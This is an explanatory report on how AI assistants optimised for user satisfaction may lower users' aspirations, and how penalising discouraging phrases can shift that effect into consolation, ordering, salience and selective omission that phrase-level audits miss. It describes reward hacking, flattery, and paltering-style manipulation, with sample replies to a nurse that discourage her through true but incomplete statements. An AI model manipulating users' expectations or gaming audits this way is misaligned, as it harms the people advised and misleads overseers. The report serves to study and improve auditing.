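# How training AI systems against discouraging phrases can hide expectation-lowering from audits

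## What does it mean for an AI system to lower someone's expectations?

Expectation-lowering is any effect of a message that reduces what the reader expects to achieve or aims for. Teachers, doctors and careers advisers do it routinely, often rightly, and so do AI systems that give advice. The concern here is with wellbeing-optimizing systems, which developers train or select to raise a measure of people's happiness or satisfaction. Such a system can improve its score by helping people get more of what they want, or by leading them to want or expect less. If developers notice the latter and penalise discouraging phrases, the phrases may disappear while the system's tone, ordering or omissions still lower readers' expectations. An auditor who checks only for the phrases will then wrongly report an improvement.

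No published experiment appears to have followed that whole sequence. The reasons to take it seriously come from related evidence, which includes theory and experiments about AI training, and research on people that was mostly done for other purposes.

### Honest bad news and unwarranted lowering

An expectation is what a person believes they are likely to achieve, and an aspiration is what they aim for. The two often match, but a person can aim for medical school while thinking the odds are poor, or give up that aim while believing they would probably get in.

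Suppose a nurse asks an AI careers assistant whether she should apply to medical school. She believes her chance of admission is 60%, but her true chance is 40%. A real applicant's true chance isn't known, so the 40% is assumed for illustration. An accurate reply should lower her expectation by 20 percentage points, and there is nothing wrong with that.

Now suppose the assistant's reply leaves her believing 25%. To judge the reply, an auditor needs to compare it with reference advice, which is accurate and complete advice on the same question. Assume she would fully accept the reference advice and end at 40%. The assistant has lowered her expectation by 35 points, and the reference advice would have lowered it by 20. The other 15 points are unwarranted lowering, which is any lowering beyond what accurate and complete advice would cause.

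The same subtraction works for aspirations. Perhaps the reference advice would leave her planning to apply, since 40% is a fair chance at something she wants badly. The assistant's reply also leaves her estimate at 40%, but after reading it she plans to seek a promotion on her ward instead. The reply has lowered her aspiration without warrant, even though her expectation is accurate.

The definition doesn't require intent or harsh wording. A blunt, gloomy reply that lowers her estimate from 60% to 40% is honest bad news, while a warm reply that lowers it to 25% is suppression, even if every sentence in it is true. Most disputes will be over the word "complete", because every adviser chooses what to include, and two honest advisers can choose differently.

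### Why a satisfaction target rewards lower aims

Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that scores each output. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common. For the careers assistant, the reward might be the satisfaction rating that users give a month after the conversation. A company can get a similar effect without training by running two versions of the assistant side by side and keeping the one with happier users. Optimization pressure is the general term for the push toward whatever scores well, whether it comes from training, filtering or choosing between versions.

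A deliberately crude formula shows where that pressure can lead:

satisfaction = attainment − aspiration

Suppose the nurse's attainment is 5 on some scale of career success and her aspiration is 8. Her satisfaction, which is attainment minus aspiration, is −3. If months of coaching would lift her attainment to 6, her satisfaction would rise to −2. Persuading her to aim for 5 instead would raise it to 0 without improving anything else in her life. A training procedure that uses only the final satisfaction score will favour the persuasion. An assistant that works through text also has little influence over admissions panels, but it has more over what the nurse thinks of her chances.

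In 1890, William James defined self-esteem as success divided by "pretensions" and observed that the fraction grows "as well by diminishing the denominator as by increasing the numerator" (quoted in Hart, Atkins and Tursi).

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the AI version a formal treatment. In their model the reward depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's own actions can change. If the person scores each step from whatever state of mind they are in at that step, the system maximises

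R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

where s is the situation and a is the system's action. Changing θ then becomes one more way of raising the total. Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self scores the first push at −100. His converted self scores every later push at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep going.

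A second example is closer to that of the nurse. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily, but the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up truly satisfied. Both examples are thought experiments whose inventors chose the numbers and dynamics. They show that the incentive exists under the stated assumptions, but not how often real training would produce systems that exploit it.

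An obvious fix is to score people against their original aims. With the aspiration fixed at 8, talking the nurse down to 5 doesn't raise the score, which stays at −3. Carroll and colleagues also examine this option and find a different fault, which they call reward lock-in. If a therapy chatbot optimises for what a user endorsed at the start, and that included unhealthy patterns of thought, it has an incentive to encourage them even if he would later have questioned them. For the nurse, a fixed target would remove the incentive to discourage her, but it would also give the assistant no credit for helping her revise an aim based on a mistaken figure of 60%.

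### How well the formula fits real happiness

The best experimental support comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had 26 people make 150 choices each between a certain sum of money and a gamble, and asked every two or three trials how happy they were at that moment. Earnings rose over the session, but happiness did not. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end on a 0–100 scale, a difference within the range of chance. The ratings tracked whether recent results had beaten expectations. A result of £0 lowered happiness when the alternative was winning £2 and raised it when the alternative was losing £2.

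For a single recent gamble, and leaving out the way older trials fade from influence, their model reduces to

happiness = w₀ + w₂ × EV + w₃ × (reward − EV)

EV is the gamble's expected value, the average amount it pays, and w₀ is a baseline. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the person got and what they expected. Both weights, w₂ and w₃, were positive, and w₃ was larger. Collecting the terms in EV gives a coefficient of w₂ − w₃, which is negative, so a person is happier with a given result if they expected less. The full model accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. The pattern held among 18,420 people who played a version of the task on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed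 the results.

The support is only partial, because Rutledge and colleagues varied expectations about small gambles, while the formula is about aspirations. Their experiment didn't test what happens when someone gives up an aspiration as large as a career. Their ratings also measured passing mood, not satisfaction with life as a whole.

The effect of lowering expectations also depends on when happiness is measured. Before the result of a gamble arrives, there is no prediction error, and the only term left in the model is w₂ × EV, which is positive. Low expectations therefore make people less happy while they wait, as Rutledge and colleagues point out. If the careers assistant is scored by a rating at the end of the chat, a discouraging reply may lower its score and flattery may raise it. The incentive to lower expectations is stronger when the rating comes after the result, or after the nurse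 has settled into a smaller plan.

Later work suggests that even the quantity inside the bracket is wrong for some settings. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a learning task in which reward size and probability varied independently. Happiness depended on errors in predicting whether a reward would come, not on variables irrelevant to learning. A model that measures attainment and aspiration as amounts on a single scale, and treats happiness as the difference between them, cannot represent this result.

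The formula has one more gap, which is the most serious one for using a satisfaction score to measure welfare. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an artificial agent's happiness as the value of what it obtains minus the value it expected, and list pessimism as one source of it, along with luck. Pessimism raises happiness only while the agent's expectations are wrong, since an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. They then construct a case in which pessimism does not raise happiness at all. An agent can stay where it is and receive 0 forever, or lose 1 once and receive 2 at every step after that. If the agent starts with a slightly negative estimate of the second option, it never tries it, and its happiness stays at 0. An agent that starts with a slightly positive estimate takes the loss and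 then receives more than it expected until its expectations catch up.

Applying to medical school is similar, with the burden coming early and the benefit later. If the nurse never applies, she never gets a result that could correct her 25% estimate. Her score under the satisfaction formula rises from −3 to 0, but the formula has no term for what she might have attained. This is only an analogy, since Daswani and Leike were describing software, and they call their own comparison with human happiness data inconclusive.

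### Contentment with less, outside the laboratory

Economists call a related pattern "happy peasants and frustrated achievers", also the title of a working paper by Graham and Nikolova (2013). Some people with little report being content, while some who have done well report the opposite. An earlier paper, *Frustrated Achievers* (Graham and Pettinato, 2001), compared what 500 Peruvian households said about their economic progress with their measured spending between 1991 and 2000. Among households whose spending had grown by 30% or more, 44% said they were worse off than before and only 30% said they were better off. Among those whose spending had fallen by 30% or more, 23% said they were better off. Graham and Pettinato attribute much of this to reference norms, the standards people compare themselves with, which were lower in the countryside. Among upwardly mobile respondents, 49% in cities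 judged their progress negatively, against 20% in rural areas. Russian surveys also found frustrated achievers, but very few people who had lost income felt better off. Even in Peru, the evidence for contentment among people who had lost ground is weaker, since it rests on about fourteen households if the percentages cover the whole sample. People also misremember what they earned a decade ago, and Graham and Pettinato say they cannot tell whether frustration causes unhappiness or the reverse. The surveys did not study messages that lower people's aims, so they are evidence only that people's satisfaction can differ from what their circumstances would suggest.

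Philosophers discuss the same separation as a matter of adaptive preferences, which, according to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, typically arise when people scale back their desires to fit what is probable or at least possible. The classic example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable against the utilitarian view that a good outcome is one that satisfies people's desires. The book's preface points out that if preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them. On Elster's account, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains it, people adapt unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting what they cannot have, which suggests that asking them whether they have adapted may not reveal it. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* applies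 the idea to young people who had rejected higher education, a decision close to the nurse's. But Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A nurse who hears accurate advice, thinks it over and decides that she would rather run a ward may have adapted in this way, and the definition of unwarranted lowering does not cover her case.

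### Penalties, filters and three kinds of audit

Developers who want to stop an assistant from discouraging people can use several tools that act on wording. They can apply a penalty, a number subtracted from the reward when an output has a feature they dislike, such as one point for each use of "unrealistic". They can use a training filter to remove unwanted examples, such as conversations containing "you should give up", before the system learns from them. To catch discouragement that a word list would miss, they can use a language-model judge, a second AI model that receives the message with instructions and returns a score or a label, such as "discouraging: yes".

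All of these tools act on carriers, the features of a message that lower expectations. A carrier can be a phrase, a tone, an ordering or an omission. Displacement occurs when penalizing flagged carriers increases the use of unflagged ones. For example, an assistant might stop writing "unrealistic" and start opening every reply to a nurse with the cost of tuition.

Auditors can look for trouble in three places.

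- **Phrase-level content audit.** The auditor checks single messages for discouraging wording, with a word list, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or a language-model judge. In the nurse's case, the auditor searches the reply for expressions such as "out of reach" and passes it if none turns up.
- **Corpus-level content audit.** The auditor compares many messages to find patterns that no single message shows. Given several thousand replies about medical school, the auditor might count how often tuition comes before admission rates when the user is a nurse, and how often when the user is a biology graduate with similar grades.
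- **Effect-based audit.** The auditor measures how messages change what people believe, aim for or do, compared with a control. One group of nurses reads the assistant's reply and a similar group reads the reference advice, and everyone then estimates their chance of admission and says whether they plan to apply. If the first group averages 25% and the second 40%, the auditor has found the 15 points without flagging a single word.

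## Can a message with no discouraging phrase lower what people aim for?

A message with no discouraging phrase can probably lower what people aim for, and the best evidence comes from teaching. Students who read kind feedback that consoled them for a poor maths result and promised them easier work expected lower grades than students who read neutral or practical feedback. The evidence on ordering, salience and selective detail is less direct, because the main experiments measured votes, purchases or bargains instead of people's aims. None of these experiments tested career advice from an AI system, so the evidence applies to it only by analogy.

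A fixed set of facts makes the carriers easier to compare. Suppose that 40% of applicants with the nurse's record get into medical school, that training takes six years, and that bursaries cover half the cost for nurses. A plain reply might read:

> About four in ten applicants with your record get a place. The entrance exam is in September, and most people prepare for about ten weeks. Training takes six years and is expensive, but bursaries cover half the cost for nurses.

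This reply and the rewrites below contain no phrases such as "unrealistic" or "out of reach", so a check against a list of such phrases would pass them all.

### Tone

Tone is the attitude a message expresses toward the reader and her prospects, apart from the facts it gives. The assistant can keep every fact and change the attitude:

> It takes courage to ask this, and you are a wonderful nurse whatever any medical school decides. About four in ten applicants with your record get a place, so please don't be hard on yourself. The entrance exam is in September, and most people prepare for about ten weeks, but nobody is asking you to take on that pressure. Training takes six years and is expensive, but bursaries cover half the cost for nurses.

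This reply consoles the nurse for a rejection she hasn't had. People usually console someone after bad news, so she may conclude that a knowledgeable adviser expects her to fail, and then lower her own estimate of her chances.

In Study 4 of *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math*, Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012) tested this kind of consolation on 54 students at a competitive American university. Each student imagined scoring 65% on the first test in a calculus course and then meeting the professor. In every version, the professor called the student talented in general, said they cared and offered to stay in contact. The control group read only that. In the comfort version, the professor also said that not everyone is a "math person", mentioned the student's success in other subjects, and promised to call on them less in class and give them easier tasks. In the strategy version, the professor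 also told the student to change their study methods and consider a tutor, and promised to call on them more and give them harder tasks.

The students then predicted their final grade by choosing among five evenly spaced marks from 35% to 95%. The averages work out at about 71% after comfort feedback, 78% after control feedback and 81% after strategy feedback. Comfort feedback also left students less motivated, and more convinced that the professor thought maths ability was fixed and expected little of them. This fits the idea that students infer low expectations from consolation and then adopt them. The experiment didn't test that sequence, though. It showed only that the feedback changed both what students thought the professor expected of them and what they expected of themselves.

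In *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck (2012)*, Bonilla (2025) repeated the experiment with 54 Stanford undergraduates and preregistered it, recording the plan publicly in advance. Comfort feedback again had the worst results on all four measures, and most of the gaps were wider than in the original.

| Shortfall after comfort feedback | Rattan and colleagues | Bonilla |
|---|---|---|
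| Expected grade, compared with control | 7.5 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| Expected grade, compared with strategy | 10 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Motivation (1–7), compared with control | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Motivation (1–7), compared with strategy | 1.9 | 2.5 |

These effects are large. Bonilla reports them as Cohen's f, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. By convention, an f of 0.4 or more is large. For expected grades, f was 0.45 in the original and 0.80 in the replication.

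The replication was a course project that reused the same imagined professor, so it shows that students respond reliably to this script but doesn't show that real feedback has the same effect. Bonilla asked Rattan for the original materials, got no reply, and obtained the full set of questions from colleagues who knew the scales. A scheduling mistake also opened the survey early, and 45 people completed it before Bonilla could make a small planned change to the information sheet. None of this is likely to explain such wide gaps. An earlier report under the same title is an unfilled template for the same project, so it doesn't count as a second replication.

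A more serious problem is that neither experiment isolates tone. The control group also read the professor's compliments and assurances of care, and expected almost as high a grade as the strategy group, so warmth alone can't explain the comfort group's lower expectations. The difference came from consolation for low ability and easier work, which are partly matters of content. A language-model judge might well flag the remark about "math people", even if a list of harsh phrases would miss it. The reply to the nurse is subtler than the professor's script, and its effect could be much smaller.

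The results also don't show that the comfort group's lower expectations were unwarranted. The professor and the course were imaginary, so there was no actual final grade to compare with the predictions. The comfort group's 71% may have been more realistic than the strategy group's 81%.

Advisers may be more likely to console people like this if they believe ability is mostly genetic. In another experiment by Rattan and colleagues, 95 undergraduates read an article that presented maths intelligence as either mostly genetic or mostly developed, then imagined teaching a pupil who scored 65%. Those who read the genetic version were more willing to console the pupil for lacking talent (3.7 against 2.6 on an eight-point scale). Neither group was very willing, but the result suggests that consolation can convey a low opinion the adviser never states. The same association appeared among 41 doctoral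 students in maths-related fields, nearly all of whom had teaching experience.

Harsh wording can imply high expectations. In *Teacher communications and student interpretations* (1994), 178 children read one of three replies a teacher might give to a failing pupil. One was "I expect to hear better answers than that from you". The more anger sixth-graders inferred in the teacher, the more they blamed the failure on lack of effort, and the more effort they predicted from the pupil afterwards. Third-graders who inferred more anger predicted less effort. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager et al. (2014) taught students at a low-income high school to read criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in their potential, and African American students' grades rose. An audit that penalises severity could therefore remove some messages that raise expectations.

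### Help and praise as signs of low ability

The assistant might also offer, unasked, to find the nurse a shorter course that is easier to get into. She may welcome this or take it as a judgment on her chances.

Graham and Barker (1990), in *The Down Side of Help*, showed children a teacher who gave one boy a hint on a maths problem and gave another boy no help. Six-year-olds thought the boy who received the hint was less smart, though younger children did not. Siegle (2000), in *Avoid the Appearance of Unsolicited Help*, a guide for teachers, also credits Graham and Barker with showing that students who get help think less of themselves, but the children who watched that scene were judging the boys in it.

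Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, studied how help affects its recipients in three preregistered experiments with 619 children aged seven to nine in the Netherlands. Each child solved six puzzles and was told that three answers were right, whatever the real score. A researcher then supposedly decided whether the child needed help, and the computer gave the answer to the next puzzle, a hint or nothing. Across the three experiments, children who received help rated their own ability about 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale than those who received none. A hint lowered the ratings about as much as the full answer did.

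The third experiment came closest to measuring aspirations, since it also tracked what children chose to attempt next. Those who had received help sought fewer challenges, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, but persisted about as long as the others. The second experiment, which ran over Zoom during the pandemic, used the same measure of challenge seeking and found no effect. The children also had little to infer, because the computer told them that a researcher had decided they needed help, which is a stronger signal than an unrequested suggestion from a careers assistant.

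Help often does good. *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025) describes clear benefits of seeking help and finds the risk mainly in help that is intrusive or that children haven't asked for. In *Teacher communications and student interpretations*, the most hopeful predictions followed an offer to go through the mistake and work out the answer together. The nurse did ask for advice, but offering to find her something easier changes the goal of her request, which an offer to help her prepare for the exam would not do.

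Praise can also imply low ability when the achievement is small. If the assistant congratulates the nurse on finding the application form, she may wonder whether it expected little of her. One explanation is that people praise effort, so praise for an easy success suggests she needed a lot of it. A simpler explanation is that people praise results that exceed their expectations.

Many people do not react this way. Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, gave 141 Germans aged 11 to 96 a story about two students who both passed an easy test and failed a hard one. The teacher praised only one student for passing and blamed only the other for failing. About 43% of participants concluded that the teacher thought the praised student was less able, and 47% concluded the opposite. An earlier review that Kaspar and Stelz cite found that an average of 64% drew the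 first conclusion. Because the story combines praise with blame, the study cannot isolate the effect of praise. Still, the near-even split suggests that an average effect close to zero could hide many people whom the praise discouraged. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), a review, also concludes that praise can raise motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what it conveys.

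### Ordering

Ordering is the sequence in which a message presents its contents. Here is the plain reply with its three sentences reversed:

> Training takes six years and is expensive, but bursaries cover half the cost for nurses. The entrance exam is in September, and most people prepare for about ten weeks. About four in ten applicants with your record get a place.

The start of a reply can shape how a reader interprets the rest. If the nurse first reads about six expensive years, she may see "four in ten" as poor odds on a large gamble, though the same figure might have looked encouraging at the top of the reply. She may also stop reading before she reaches it. But people sometimes remember best what they read last, in which case this order would help her.

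Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, ran five randomised experiments on the order of search results with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine that gave each group the same pages but ranked them to favour different candidates. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many participants didn't notice the bias.

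The sample is large, but the analogy with a short reply is weak. People seldom open low-ranked search results, so the ranking changed what participants read as well as the order they read it in, whereas a nurse who reads a three-sentence reply sees all of it. The search experiments are more relevant to a long reply, or to an assistant that lists twenty possible careers and puts medicine eighteenth. They also studied undecided voters, and a nurse who has wanted to be a doctor for years may be harder to influence.

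### Salience

Salience is how strongly a detail stands out. The assistant can keep the facts in their original order and enlarge one of them:

> About four in ten applicants with your record get a place. The entrance exam is in September, and most people prepare for about ten weeks. You deserve to go into this with your eyes open, so do picture the six years of training. That is more than 300 weekends, many of them spent with a textbook, and you would probably have to miss some birthdays and holidays. The training is expensive, but bursaries cover half the cost for nurses.

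Nothing in the additions is false, and some applicants would be glad of them. But this version makes the burden easy to imagine, while the benefit stays abstract because the message doesn't describe a day of working as a doctor. People tend to give more weight to what they notice and can picture.

A field experiment shows that making information more noticeable can change decisions even when people already know it. For three weeks, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tagged some of the goods in a grocery store with prices that included sales tax. The tags didn't change what shoppers paid at the till, but sales of the tagged goods fell by about 8% compared with goods without them. A survey found that most shoppers knew which goods were taxable.

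The experiment measured real behaviour and isolated salience well, which gives it an advantage over imagined conversations with a professor. But choosing a shampoo takes seconds, while the nurse can spend months thinking about medical school, and other people can remind her of whatever the assistant played down. The experiment also provides little evidence about how long an effect on a major decision would last.

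### Selective detail and what it implies

Selective detail means including some relevant facts and leaving out others. Suppose that medical schools admit 20% of all applicants, although the figure for people with the nurse's record is 40%. The assistant could write:

> Medical schools see many wonderful applicants, and about one in five gets a place. The entrance exam is in September, and most people prepare for about ten weeks. Training takes six years and is expensive. Whatever you decide, your patients are lucky to have you.

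Every statement in the reply is true, but it omits the bursaries and the rate for people like her. If she gives seven-eighths of the weight to the quoted 20% and one-eighth to her original 60%, her new estimate is 25%, which is 15 points below the accurate figure of 40%.

She has reason to give it that much weight. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation. In Kaspar and Stelz's summary, a listener is entitled to expect a speaker to be informative, clear, relevant and truthful. Listeners therefore infer things the speaker never stated, which Grice called implicatures. In his best-known example, a professor asked to recommend a student for a philosophy post praises only the student's English and attendance, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. The nurse can likewise reason that the assistant would have given a more relevant figure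 if it had one, and would have mentioned bursaries if they existed.

Two German psychologists, Groeben and Blickle, proposed that implicature could also explain why praise for an easy task sounds like an insult. Kaspar and Stelz report that an experiment comparing this account with the one based on effort supported only the effort account. Groeben and Blickle disputed the experiment's methods. However, Reisenzein, one of the experimenters, had suggested in 1990 that the two accounts could be combined, and Blickle partly combined them in 1993.

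Better evidence comes from research on paltering, the use of truthful statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments, mainly on negotiation. Negotiators who paltered tended to get more out of a deal than those who told the plain truth, which suggests that the false impression affected the other side's decisions. They also risked deadlock and damage to their reputations. Palterers tended to judge themselves by the accuracy of their words, while the people they had misled judged them by the impression they created. A phrase-level content audit also judges wording, so its standard is close to the palterers'.

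Selective detail can discourage a reader even if she infers nothing from what is left out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game in which one player knew a number and chose whether to disclose it. The informed players usually revealed good news and withheld bad news. The other players should have treated silence as a bad sign, but many were not suspicious enough, at least until they had received repeated feedback. An assistant that discouraged the nurse would withhold the good news instead, and she would be even less likely to suspect it because she has no reason to think it gains from her giving up.

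Both sets of experiments involved money and strangers with opposed interests, and neither measured career aims. They support the general claim that true but incomplete information changes decisions, but they don't show how many nurses would abandon an application.

### How large are the effects?

Subtle cues probably have less effect than the early studies suggest. Ordering and salience are typical tools of nudging, which changes how people encounter a choice without removing options or altering incentives much. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the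 same data for this bias and found an average of 0.04, with an uncertainty range that reached zero. They noted that some nudges might still work, since the results varied widely.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided part of the problem by obtaining the full records of two American nudge units, which test such changes for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. An effect of 1.4 points is negligible for a single nurse, but it would change 1,400 decisions among 100,000 nurses who consult the same assistant. An auditor would need a very large sample to detect it.

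Research on feedback has had a similar dispute. Mueller and Dweck reported in 1998 that praising children for intelligence made them cope worse with later failure than praising them for effort. Li and Bates tested this in China, in studies of about 200 children each, and did not reproduce the result. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked?* (2020) recounts the reply from Dweck and Yeager, who argued that the replication had departed from the original method and that a corrected analysis of the same data supported the original finding. The dispute shows that results can depend heavily on details of procedure.

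*Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, by Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, varied a single sentence of feedback, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a test of phrasing. After each success on an online puzzle, 150 children heard praise for ability, praise for effort, one of two "easy" comments, or only that they had finished. One "easy" comment was that it must have been an easy puzzle "for you", which might suggest that ability is fixed. The other was that it must have been easy to fit the pieces together. All the children then failed a harder puzzle. The preregistered comparisons found no difference in persistence or self-evaluation between the two "easy" comments, or between the two kinds of praise. However, with 30 children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard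 deviations, and could easily have missed an effect half that size.

The nudge dispute concerns changes in presentation, so it most weakens the case that ordering and salience affect what people aim for. It has less bearing on selective detail, because a perfectly rational reader would use the omitted 40% figure but would not care which of three sentences came first.

### Which carriers have the best evidence?

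Of the ways a message could lower expectations without a discouraging phrase, tone has the strongest evidence, provided that it includes consolation for low ability and an offer of easier work. It is the only one for which experiments measured people's expectations of their own success, and a preregistered replication found the same pattern. Both studies used small samples and imaginary situations. There is no comparable evidence that warmth without consolation lowers expectations, and the control group's results count against that idea.

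Selective detail ranks next by direct evidence. The experiments on paltering and disclosure are less closely related to career advice, but their results are consistent with a simple argument about information, and the effect doesn't depend on readers being irrational. Selective detail might well rank first by likely harm.

Ordering is third. The search experiments were large and randomised, but much of their effect probably came from participants never opening some of the pages, so the results apply better to long lists than to short replies.

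Salience ranks last, by a small margin. The grocery experiment was a clean test with real purchases, but it covered only one store and trivial decisions. The bias-corrected estimates for nudges also give little reason to expect that a vivid sentence about lost weekends would change someone's choice of career.

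## Why can penalising phrases move the effect instead of removing it?

Penalising discouraging phrases lowers the reward for using them, but if a satisfaction score still rises when people expect less, training will keep favouring replies that lower expectations. Replies can do this without the phrases, through consolation or selective detail.

Penalising phrases should move the effect only if three conditions hold. The reward must still rise when readers' expectations fall. Something other than the flagged phrases must be able to lower expectations as they did. And the process that generates and keeps versions of the system's behaviour must produce one that lowers expectations that way.

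The system doesn't need to intend any of this, because training favours high scores however they were produced. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) develop a theory of such failures that doesn't require intent either. They assume only that a system behaves as if it were maximising some objective, which is a standard assumption in economics.

### How the conditions arise in training, filtering and selection

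With a training penalty, the reward usually keeps its old form and developers subtract something from it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies. Their reward came from a reward model, which predicts the replies that clinical psychologists would prefer, with penalties for bad habits:

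reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits in the reply

The reward model kept overvaluing the same things. Training compared each reply with others to the same prompt and made the above-average ones more common. An invented example shows how this can produce displacement. Suppose four replies to the nurse include a blunt one and a consoling one that each score 6, and two plain ones that each score 4. The average is 5, so the blunt and consoling replies are each 1 above it. If the blunt reply then loses 4 points for its phrasing, the average drops to 4 and the consoling reply is 2 above it. Training now pushes twice as hard towards consolation, although the consoling reply's score hasn't changed.

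Filtering can have a similar effect without any penalty. Suppose developers train an assistant to imitate the 100 conversations that users rated highest. The adviser used discouraging phrases in 30 of them, lowered expectations quietly in another 30, and did neither in the remaining 40. A phrase filter deletes the first 30. The share with quiet expectation-lowering then rises from 30% to 43% (30 of 70), while the total share of discouraging conversations falls from 60% to 43%. Here the incentive comes from the ratings used to select the conversations, and the search is imitation of those that remain.

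Filters work better when the target has a recognisable vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for removing knowledge related to biological threats from training data. It sent documents with two or more terms from a blocklist to a classifier for a closer check. This suits pathogens because a document that teaches someone about a pathogen has to discuss it. An adviser can discourage a nurse without using a discouraging phrase, for example by not mentioning her bursary.

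An extreme case is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's text even though the text doesn't express it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases raised a model's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points when the content was unrelated and 18 when it contradicted the preference. Keyword analysis and a second judge supported the conclusion that the meaning of the text didn't carry the trait. The evidence covers animal preferences and pairs of the same model, a setting very different from careers advice. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested filters that estimate each training example's influence on a behaviour instead of reading its content, and found that they don't reliably filter out subliminal learning.

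Developers who choose between finished versions search far fewer possibilities than training does. If they build ten assistants, reject any that use flagged phrases and keep the one with the happiest users, they can only select a way of lowering expectations that one of the ten already uses. But over many releases, small choices in the same direction can add up. OpenAI described a related failure in May 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too agreeable. Its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users who tried the update in side-by-side tests seemed to like it. The fault was flattery, not discouragement, but it shows that a version can have a fault that neither behavioural checks nor user tests catch.

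A check also stays more useful when developers use it only to reject finished versions, rather than training against it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, by MacDermott, compares this to finding a French speaker. If you ask strangers to translate a phrase into French, the first who can will probably speak the language, but if you offer a million pounds for the translation, someone who speaks no French will get a chatbot to do it. The essay also considers the objection that rejecting versions may help little if good ones are rare and the check is weak. For example, if 1% of versions are good and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of the versions that pass are good.

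### A model with two carriers

How much of the effect survives a penalty depends on a few quantities, which a small model makes explicit. Let x₁ be the unwarranted lowering that comes from flagged phrases, and x₂ the unwarranted lowering that comes from an unflagged carrier such as consolation. The total is E = x₁ + x₂. The system's score is

wE − bE²/2 − c·x₁²/2 − c·x₂²/2

The first two terms are the reward for lowering expectations. If b is above zero, each further reduction adds less reward. The last two terms are the amounts subtracted for using each carrier.

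Optimization pressure stops changing the mix when a little more of either carrier no longer raises the score. An extra unit of lowering adds w − bE to the reward, and an extra unit from carrier 1 costs c·x₁. At the best mix the gain equals the cost for both carriers:

w − bE = c·x₁ = c·x₂

The carriers are therefore equal. If each is x, then E = 2x and w − 2bx = cx, so x = w/(2b + c). With w = 12, b = 2 and c = 2, each carrier is 2 and E is 4.

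Suppose a penalty drives the flagged phrases to zero. If consolation stayed at 2, one more unit of it would add 12 − 2 × 2 = 8 to the reward, with only 4 to offset it, so consolation increases until w − b·x₂ = c·x₂, which gives x₂ = w/(b + c) = 3. Flagged phrases have fallen by 100%, while the total effect has fallen from 4 to 3, or 25%.

Dividing the new total by the old one gives a general formula for the fall:

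share of the effect removed = c / (2(b + c))

The strength of the incentive, w, has dropped out. A stronger incentive produces more lowering both before and after the penalty, but the penalty removes the same fraction. Other values give very different results:

| Case (w = 12) | Unflagged carrier, before → after | Total effect, before → after | Fall in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, c = 2 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 25% |
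| b = 2, c = 0.2 | 2.86 → 5.45 | 5.71 → 5.45 | 4.5% |
| b = 0, c = 2 | 6 → 6 | 12 → 6 | 50% |
| b = 2, c = 2 for phrases and 20 for the substitute | 0.29 → 0.55 | 3.14 → 0.55 | 83% |

When b is zero, each additional unit of lowering has the same value however much there already is, so removing the phrases gives the system no new incentive to console people. Half the effect remains, but it wasn't displaced from the phrases, because use of the unflagged carrier hasn't increased. In the last row, the substitute is ten times as hard to use as the phrases. Its use nearly doubles after the penalty, but the penalty still removes most of the harm.

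The penalty is less effective when there are more carriers. With five equally costly carriers (phrases, tone, ordering, salience and selective detail), and b and c both set to 2, blocking the phrases reduces the total effect from 5 to 4.8, or by 4%.

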